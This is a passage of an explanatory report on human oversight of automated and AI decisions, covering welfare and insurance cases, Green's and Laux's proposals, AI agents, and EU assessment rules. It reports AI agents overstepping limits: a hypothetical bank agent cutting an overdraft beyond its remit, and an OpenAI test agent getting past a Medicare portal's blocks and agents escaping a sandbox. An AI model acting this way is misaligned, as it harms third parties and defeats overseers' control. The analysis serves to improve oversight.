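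Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the state stopped making fraud findings by software alone that year. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state then agreed to pay another $20 million. These payments came from public funds, so Michigan's taxpayers paid for the agency managers' decisions.

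### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, an American health insurer, employed doctors who signed such rejections. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that these doctors could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If a claim was for a test or procedure that wasn't on the list, the system passed it to a doctor to reject.

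Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, compared with 58 seconds for the bank's reviewer. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to process a batch of 50.

When Cigna considered adding another test to the system, its staff estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a rejection. One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, who eventually won after Cigna refused his claim for a vitamin D blood test.

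Cigna replied that ProPublica's account was biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care, and that the system uses simple sorting and no AI. The timing of the review matters, because a patient who must pay for a test afterwards is better off than one who can't have it. But she still has to pay, and she received a decision in a doctor's name.

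A better defence for Cigna would have been that when a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor will reach the same answer whether or not she reads the file, so patients gain nothing by paying for her time. That would be a good reason to let software reject such claims openly, with doctors setting and checking the list, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a doctor decided. The argument also fails for any patient whose file contains a good reason for an unusual test.

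Members of Congress and state regulators asked Cigna for explanations, and patients brought a class action in California. In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to go ahead.

### Staff who may not disagree

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software it uses to estimate how many days of rehabilitation older patients will need after leaving hospital. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the software had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. An employee held to that limit would have almost no freedom to act on her own findings, however carefully she examined the patient.

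The families who sued in 2023 allege that UnitedHealth cut off care on the basis of these predictions and disciplined employees who departed from them. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care planning and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

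In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because the court could decide them by comparing the company's actions with the promises in its policy documents. The parties then disputed which internal documents UnitedHealth must hand over. The 2025 ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true, but it suggests that a deployer's promise of human review can have legal force even where no AI law applies, if the promise appears in a contract.

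### Why simple software is still a warning

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules written by their designers and did not learn from data. Cigna describes PxDx in similar terms. A modern credit-scoring system usually derives its weights from past loans, and it should be far more accurate than MiDAS was. The 85% is therefore not a good estimate of how often the bank's refusals are wrong.

The organisational lesson also applies to AI systems because the managers' decisions didn't depend on how the software produced its outputs. Australian officials cut the calls to employers to save money, and a bank can cut its calls to applicants for the same reason. A default that assigns a debt to anyone who doesn't reply is equally harmful whether a formula or a neural network calculated the amount.

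Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show that averaging was wrong, and a retired tribunal member did so in a published article. The bank's position is worse in this respect, because the electrician can't check a statistical model that way and depends more on somebody inside the bank who can.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that responding to these cases by requiring better human review would often make things worse. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

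Green's first objection to human oversight policies is that people can't do what the policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add a person who changes nothing. Judges in many courts have real discretion, but American judges often use it to detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommends releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers are supposed to understand the system and weigh all the evidence, but experiments give little reason to expect that explanations or training will achieve this. Green adds that organisations buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

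Secondly, Green argues that requiring oversight legitimises systems that nobody should use and moves the blame down to the people who operate them. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. A detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they had chosen to use it.

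Green finds similar reasoning in a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should first have asked whether it was good enough.

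MiDAS supports his first objection, because so many findings were wrong even when an employee was involved. Robodebt fits the second less well. Australian officials had removed most of the reviewers they might have blamed, so they made welfare recipients disprove debts from up to five years earlier.

Green's evidence is limited because most of the studies he cites are about people who look at a prediction and decide whether to trust it. In the old Australian process, compliance officers instead obtained payslips, which could settle whether the debt existed. Collecting new facts gives a reviewer an advantage over the software that giving a second opinion does not. Green also notes a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The case against second opinions is strong, but a bank might still gain from having someone phone the electrician.

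### Justify first, then ask the public

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which a government agency must earn permission before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He does not want algorithms to run without people.

In the first stage, the agency writes a justification. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the software is, and he gives facial recognition by police as an example. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which means that it has passed rigorous tests and that outsiders can examine it. The answers suggest who should decide:

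| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | People, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If staff will make decisions with an algorithm, the agency must also show that the two work well together. Developers would test the combination first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will use it, and the agency would adopt it only if decisions improved. The agency would keep monitoring those decisions afterwards, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

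In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure American regulators follow, in which they publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them.

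Under Green's proposal, a manager would need evidence that one reviewer could handle 500 files before approving a plan to assign them. If the plan failed, people would ask why she had approved it before they asked what the reviewer had been doing. Operators could still be blamed, but less so when their managers had no evidence that the task was possible.

### Would it have stopped Robodebt?

The first stage would have required the evidence that Australian officials had but didn't use. According to the inquiry, the pilot implied that 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because of averaging. An agency that had to report this before the launch would have found it very hard to justify the scheme.

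But Robodebt also had a written proposal and the approval of elected ministers. Officials won that approval by leaving income averaging out of the proposal. In 2017, officials at first withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, then gave him a false explanation of it. Requiring a written justification does little if the people who write it also control which facts reviewers see.

Publishing how the scheme worked would probably have changed the outcome. Welfare groups and academic lawyers spotted the flaw in averaging soon after they learned how the scheme worked, and the inquiry thought that an open request to change the law would certainly have met opposition in parliament and outside it. Informing outsiders is therefore at least as important a part of Green's second stage as the vote at the end. The inquiry recommended milder measures that would not require the government to get permission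 in advance. It said the government should publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can scrutinise them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

Prior approval has drawbacks that Green discusses only briefly. Suppose a new scoring system would cut the bank's wrong refusals from 20 a day to 10. If tests and hearings took a year of 250 working days, 2,500 more people would be wrongly refused than if the bank had adopted the system immediately. But the bank can't know the new system is that much better until somebody has tested it, so this is a much stronger argument against a slow hearing than against requiring evidence. The Robodebt figures show what can happen when an organisation skips both the tests and the hearing.

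Repeated approval is a harder problem. Providers update software every few months, and an agency may use dozens of systems. Requiring a new hearing for each change will lead agencies to keep old versions with known faults, but exempting updates means an agency can win approval for a cautious version and change it later. A city council with 40 justifications on one evening's agenda could also end up giving approval as nominal as that of the bank's reviewer. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses, which reduces the number of approvals, but somebody still has to decide which uses are high-stakes.

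He designed it for governments, and the second stage doesn't transfer easily to a bank. Citizens can claim the right to decide how their welfare office treats them, but it is less clear who should vote on a private lender's software. A financial regulator could demand the evidence instead. Customers would then have to trust the regulator to read it, and the bank would probably insist on keeping much of it secret.

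### What individual review still adds

Even a well-tested system will encounter cases its designers didn't foresee, and a hearing before launch can't account for an illness two years later. This is a reason to keep individual review for unusual cases, as in the last two cells of Green's table. The 460 ordinary files in the bank's queue may need little discretion, while the 40 with letters and explanations need much more.

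Appeals can also reveal faults in the whole system. The Australian tribunal found the flaw in Robodebt in individual cases years before the government admitted it, but the department treated each ruling as a correction to one person's file. The inquiry recommended publishing significant rulings and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. A bank could likewise treat every successful complaint as a possible sign of many similar refusals.

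Green objects that appeals put the work on people who have already been harmed, and the estimates from Cigna suggest that few will appeal. So appeals can't replace checks before a decision. But they can still uncover errors when a manager is unwilling to look for them.

Respect for the person also remains a reason for individual review, but only if the reviewer listens to them. Signing off on a fraud accusation in 1.2 seconds shows a welfare recipient no more respect than leaving the decision to a machine.

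### Designing for distrust

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of the evidence that reviewers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. He argued in 2023 that democracies have built institutions to limit the damage when officials aren't wise or honest, and have never relied on them being so. Elections, courts and terms of office are all a kind of organised distrust. He proposes to treat the human overseers of AI the same way, assuming that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives.

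He sets out six principles for this. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, for example, and hold their role for limited periods. Several people should share important decisions, and courts or other bodies should be able to review them. At the bank, this might mean that reviewers rotate every few months, that two people must agree before anyone changes the daily quota, and that the team that audits refusals doesn't report to the manager who saves money from those refusals.

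Laux also distinguishes between oversight that forms part of a decision and oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. The bank's reviewer is an example of the first, since no refusal goes out until he clicks, and an appeals officer is an example of the second. The distinction is useful because reviewers tend to fail through haste and habit, while appeals officers tend to fail because they never hear from most of the people affected.

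Laux's proposal mostly complements Green's, because Green asks whether an organisation should adopt a system at all and Laux asks how to organise the people who oversee it afterwards. Laux's principles would have made the deception in Robodebt harder, because more people outside the department would have had a right to question it. Applying them costs money, though, and a bank that won't pay for a second reviewer is unlikely to pay for a separate audit team unless someone requires it to. The principles also rest on political theory, and nobody has shown by experiment that rotating reviewers or using more of them catches more errors.

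### Humanwashing

By 2026, critics were using the word "humanwashing" for advertising human review without evidence that it does anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They criticise the use of the phrase "human in the loop", which comes from engineering. There, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can step in and change them. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. According to Wilson and colleagues, organisations benefit from the confusion because the phrase suggests that a person has control when they may only be receiving information.

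They urge anyone who comes across the phrase to ask whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, they also urge asking what effect that person has and what evidence there is for it. They call a human role in decisions likely humanwashing if it has no evident effect.

The paper contains no new data and relies largely on Green and on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The meta-analysis's mixed results are a good reason to doubt that human review automatically improves decisions, but they don't show that reviewers add nothing. Wilson and colleagues call for surveys and fieldwork on how reviewers intervene and how often they override the AI.

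Like the EDPS's standard of effective oversight, their test could count against a careful reviewer who overturns little because the system is very good. The test works better if "effect" includes what the reviewer found out as well as what he overturned. A bank that advertises human review could then publish how many applicants its reviewers contacted last year, how many refusals they reversed, and how much time they had for each file.

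## AI agents that act without approval or beyond it

The bank's reviewer can still approve the electrician's loan because the AI's refusal has no effect until he confirms it. An AI agent acts through other software instead of only recommending, so some of its actions can affect the electrician before anyone has looked at them. The reviewer may have to approve steps in a process already under way, or find out afterwards what the agent did.

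### One refusal, from access to effect

In the earlier example, the bank authorises the agent only to draft refusal letters. To write them, the agent has to read loan files and account balances, so an IT manager gives it a login. The bank's account software has a single role for branch staff, and anyone with that role can change overdraft limits as well as read balances. The software supplier would need a month to build a read-only role, so the IT manager doesn't ask for one.

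One morning the agent reads the electrician's file, finds the low score and drafts the letter. It also sees that she has an overdraft of €3,000. Its instructions include a general sentence about limiting the bank's exposure to risky customers, so it plans to cut the overdraft as well. It sends the reviewer a request: "Complete refusal for case 217?" He takes this to mean filing the letter, and approves. The agent sends the letter and cuts the overdraft to zero. That afternoon her payment for a delivery of cable fails, and the wholesaler sells the cable to someone else.

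The bank can restore the overdraft in a minute, but it can't give her back the cable or the job she needed it for. People at the bank had several chances to intervene:

| Moment | What a person could do | What that person would have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| The bank grants access | Insist on a read-only login | That the staff role also allows changes to accounts |
| The agent plans its steps | Strike out the overdraft cut | Which steps go beyond drafting a letter |
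| The agent asks for approval | Refuse, or ask what "complete" covers | What each action will do to the customer |
| The agent acts | Stop it | Which actions have already taken effect |
| The payment fails | Restore the overdraft and compensate her | What the agent changed, and when |

The IT manager had the first and best chance to prevent this. He could have protected every customer at once with a narrower login, without knowing anything about the electrician. The reviewer had a harder job. He could read a tradesman's accounts, so he was competent to review a credit score, but nobody had told him what the agent's login permitted.

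Asking him about every step wouldn't solve this. If each of the day's 500 refusals takes six steps, he gets 3,000 requests in seven hours of work. That leaves about eight seconds for each request, compared with 50 seconds for each file before.

### How approval changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of how people supervise AI agents in practice. Much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can choose to have all actions approved automatically. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the study.

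According to jc-aiwiki's summary *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, new users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent approve everything in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

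The two trends are compatible because a programmer who approves each action can object by refusing a request, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she has turned the requests off, interrupting is the main way she can object while the agent works. She has moved from approving actions ("in the loop") to monitoring them ("on the loop"), and the study can't establish whether she watches closely enough for this to work. Half of the agent's turns last less than about 45 seconds, which gives her little time to step in. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

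Experience may not have caused all of the change. Anthropic notes that some users may have changed the default because they preferred the agent to act more independently. Its figures on automatic approval also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to the captions in MarketNews' *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, so the experienced users were very heavy users. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then.

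Users who did receive approval requests granted 93% of them, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. This rate doesn't show how many approvals were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

None of these figures measures harm. To measure it, researchers would have to know which actions were wrong, how many of those the users let through, and what happened next. The figures also come from programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of their code and are usually the first to suffer from their own mistakes. The bank's reviewer approves actions that affect other people, and his employer sets his quota. He has less reason than a programmer to interrupt, but nobody has measured how much less often he would.

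### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approval erodes largely because of how companies design and deploy agents. The user wants the agent to finish her task, but she is supposed to guard against what it might do. The agent interrupts her with requests so often that she stops reading them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, she would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it has chosen and what it has already done, and the agent produces all of this faster than she can read it.

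She therefore falls back on quick impressions, and she also loses practice at the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the people who must step in when a machine fails get little practice while it is working. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of what the agents do. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them without any developer intending it, and the next user will have even less information to judge by.

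The evidence for the steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment of its own and presents the feedback loop as a risk. Their argument that skills decline rests partly on programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Research on agents at work is only beginning. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) criticise most studies of oversight for either using artificial checking tasks or staying conceptual. Their own qualitative study of software developers found, as Mitchell and colleagues report it, that experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study shows that these habits exist, but not how common or harmful they are.

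A prompt such as "Complete refusal for case 217?" is badly designed even if the reviewer has lost no skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents present related actions together for review and stop for explicit verification before a consequential step. The deploying organisation would also ensure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from it, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

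People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues dispute the comparison because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they are supposed to authorise while a long plan is running. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but not to expect that they won't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more, which might be a sign of adaptation. Providers could add pauses that make people stop and think, but people may dislike them, so a provider that adds them could lose customers to one that doesn't.

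### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent exceeded its authority in a case that led to a parliamentary hearing. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. The model ran without all the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI gave it research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

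Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Other reports give the date as 18 June, as it was still that day in California. The portal blocked its access to some information, but the agent got in anyway. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent retrieved anyone's medical records.

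OpenAI was using its own model, so it was in effect both provider and deployer. It had no other company to blame, unlike the bank and its software supplier, which might blame each other. The affected party was Services Australia, which runs Medicare's services and succeeded the department behind Robodebt. It wasn't a customer of OpenAI and didn't know about the agent, so it couldn't refuse any of the agent's steps or demand an explanation.

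OpenAI found the breach because of another in July, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Two Hugging Face employees co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI then searched its earlier training and testing records for similar cases.

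OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

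OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its account was still unreliable. The email of 10 September said that the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

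The government's first account was incomplete too. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Marles described the agent's contact with the websites of three other public bodies as apparently normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI said that its models had also obtained internal configuration data from two of the three, though it was unclear how much of its data the Victorian health department had meant to restrict. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

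On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said that the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information. He also accepted that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Kwon's promises included immediate notice of any breach, closer monitoring during training, and a review of tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

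The committee obtained an explanation, asked questions and reached a judgement, which its chair expressed as "utterly unacceptable". It is less certain what consequences will follow. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report security incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It will also consider a new offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

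The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" a reporting duty, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government intends to put an AI bill to parliament in 2027. At the October hearings, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* by the Czech broadcaster ČT24. Head Topics adds that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The government has kept the review's full report secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security.

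The direct harm was small, as ministers said. It is worrying for accountability, though, that the committee could question OpenAI only because the company had reported itself. After the Hugging Face attack, the computer scientist Toby Walsh had already told SBS News, in *'Literally terrifying'*, that the public was relying on the company's goodwill to learn what was happening. Services Australia had noticed nothing for 83 days, whereas the electrician would at least notice that her payment had failed.

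### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to enable a reviewer, among other things, to understand how a system behaves and to halt it safely. Both are easier to provide for a credit-scoring system than for an agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes, without saying so, that people can set a system's boundaries when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. Agents make these assumptions harder to rely on because they plan, adapt and use outside tools. The article opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave staff steep discounts when they asked. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A supervisor might well have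 stopped the console giveaway, but would have had little reason to object to any single discount, because the loss came from many discounts added together.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers, declines and schedules dozens of messages an hour. The agent saves her no work if she checks every message, but if she looks only for patterns, the harm may be done before she sees one. For example, the agent may already have slowly offended half her collaborators.

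An agent is also harder to stop safely than a scoring system. If the bank switches off its scoring system, applicants wait, but if it switches off its agent halfway through a case, the electrician may have lost her overdraft without receiving the letter giving the reason. A stop button prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, so the bank also needs a way to find out what the agent has done and reverse what it can.

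Article 14 may not apply to an agent, because it covers only high-risk systems. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan clearly serves a high-risk purpose. One that only writes letters about decisions already made might not, even if its login also lets it cut a customer's overdraft. A classification based mainly on the provider's intentions can leave out the damage an agent could do with the access its deployer gives it.

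Despite these criticisms, Article 14 can still be useful for agents, because it doesn't require a reviewer to understand every action as it happens. Baum and colleagues argue that people can also oversee an agent by deciding beforehand what it may do, and that this is arguably in line with the article.

### Limits set beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible for an agent write down its rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to a human. The agent works within these limits, and a human checks its work along the way when one of those conditions arises. Afterwards, the responsible person inspects what the agent did, including the reasons it recorded, and revises the limits for the next round.

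Managers have long delegated to people this way, setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. But employees bring a great deal of unspoken knowledge, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that she can't rely on either with an agent, so she must write down what she would leave unsaid to a colleague. For example, a loan officer asked to draft a refusal letter would know not to change the customer's overdraft, but an agent needs a rule against it, and preferably a login that doesn't allow it.

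The proposal includes repeated revision because nobody can write a complete set of rules at the first attempt. Baum and colleagues also identify four places where it can fail: the person may specify the wrong limits, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not follow them, or nobody may inspect the results properly. The Medicare breach involved at least the last two. OpenAI says its models were supposed to use published statistics, but the agent didn't keep to that limit and the company took nearly two months to notice. Telling an agent not to do something is a weaker safeguard than withholding the permission to do it. But the Medicare portal's technical barriers failed as well, so the deployer still has to inspect what the agent did.

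The other response to the dilemma is to require approval only for consequential steps. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, several executives recommend reserving human review for decisions that are unusual, high-impact or hard to reverse. In the article's example, an agent settles small invoice differences itself and sends odd cases to a person with the supporting records. A change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check outside the agent's control. The executives work for companies with an interest in AI, and the article reports their experience but does not test the method.

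They would still leave more time to review each request. If the bank's agent had to ask only about the 40 files with letters or explanations and about 20 proposed changes to accounts, it would make 60 requests a day, which leaves seven minutes for each. This doesn't solve the vending machine's problem, in which no single step looks important. For that, the bank could also limit totals, so that the agent has to stop if, say, it has proposed changes to ten accounts in an hour.

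Singapore has included both ideas in official guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess an agent's risks and restrict its tools and data before they deploy it, and to decide which actions need human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also covers technical controls and what the agent's users need to know. The authority wrote it for agents, so a bank will find it more practical than Article 14 for deciding what an agent may access. But the framework is voluntary, so ignoring it would not in itself oblige a bank to give the electrician an explanation.

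### What to decide before granting access

A deployer can't reasonably be asked to predict every action an agent will take. It often knows less about the model than the provider does, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this difference in knowledge worse. But the deployer does control its own accounts, files and staff, and before it connects an agent to them it can settle a number of questions. For the bank they would include:

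- What is the narrowest access that lets the agent do its task? If the software has no suitable role, the bank can wait for one or do without the agent.
- Which actions can the bank not fully undo? For these, the agent should have to state the action and its effect, as in "Cut this customer's overdraft from €3,000 to zero today?"
- Who approves such actions, how many a day, and with what information on the screen?
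- What total of smaller actions makes the agent stop?
- Who can withdraw its access at any hour, what happens to half-finished cases, and has anybody tried it?
- Who looks for unauthorised actions, and how soon must the bank tell the people affected, including those who aren't its customers?

Someone also has to be responsible for the answers. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make, one of the executives in ITPro's article, says that a workflow without a person's name on it shouldn't be running. Naming someone helps only if that person can change the agent's access or suspend it, which she also insists on.

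How much work the bank should put into these questions depends on what the agent can access. An agent that sorts payslips in a closed folder might need ten minutes' thought, while one with a login to customer accounts justifies a month's delay. The bank may have no record of whether the IT manager who didn't ask for the read-only role weighed that delay against the risk to customers.

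## Records and tests that show whether oversight took place

If the IT manager did weigh the month's delay against the risk to customers, he can show it only if he wrote it down. The reviewer needs a written record too. If an ombudsman asks about the electrician's refusal a year later, the reviewer will have handled some 125,000 more files and is unlikely to remember her file.

The bank can produce three kinds of evidence. Assessments written before it starts using the system show what review it planned, records of individual decisions show what happened to a particular applicant, and tests show whether reviewers notice wrong outputs. Each can exist without the others. A bank may have a careful plan that its managers ignore, or a reviewer who does well in tests but had no time to check the electrician's application before refusing it.

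### Assessments before the first use

Article 35 of the GDPR already requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* lists systematic and extensive automated processing, including profiling, among the cases that need a DPIA, so the bank needs one for its credit scoring. The bank must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk remains that the bank can't manage, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

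Human review appears in a data protection impact assessment only if the bank presents it as a measure against one of the risks, because the assessment has no compulsory heading for it.

The AI Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has to cover human oversight. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule, Article 27, as amended in 2026. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that uses such a system to judge creditworthiness is therefore covered, but a private employer that screens job applicants with AI usually isn't.

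The bank must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also describe "the implementation of human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use", and say what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template.

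The assessment must describe how the deployer implements the oversight measures in the provider's manual. A bank can't give that description if it has decided not to implement them. At least for deployers that have to do this assessment, this supports the stricter reading of Article 26, under which they must carry out the measures.

However, Article 27 requires the bank to describe the review, not to prove that it works. The bank could write that "a trained employee reviews every refusal" and leave out details that would alarm an authority, such as that one employee confirms up to 500 refusals a day, in about 50 seconds each, without seeing the applicant's income history. The article also doesn't require the bank to wait for approval or publish the assessment. But the authority would have the bank's account on file and could compare it with the logs if the electrician complained.

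Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, applies to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus requires the European Commission's AI Office to develop the official template for this assessment, including an automated tool, but the template is still a Commission draft. A deployer may refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or copy parts of it, so it need not write a new description of the same processing.

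The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is also preparing a standard template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Liebermann (2026) reports in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* that the Board published its draft on 14 April 2026 and took comments until 9 June. Organisations may use their own format instead.

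The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts for a December 2025 report. It found that many people working with high-risk AI systems don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically, according to a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025). Templates could help. A bank could use one to remember to mention its human reviewer, for example, but someone would still have to ask whether the reviewer can do the job.

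### What a log can prove

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events in a log while they run. The log must help people recognise when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and support the monitoring that providers and deployers each have to carry out.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't list which events most systems must record. For remote biometric identification, however, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require a loan system's log to identify the employee who confirmed a refusal.

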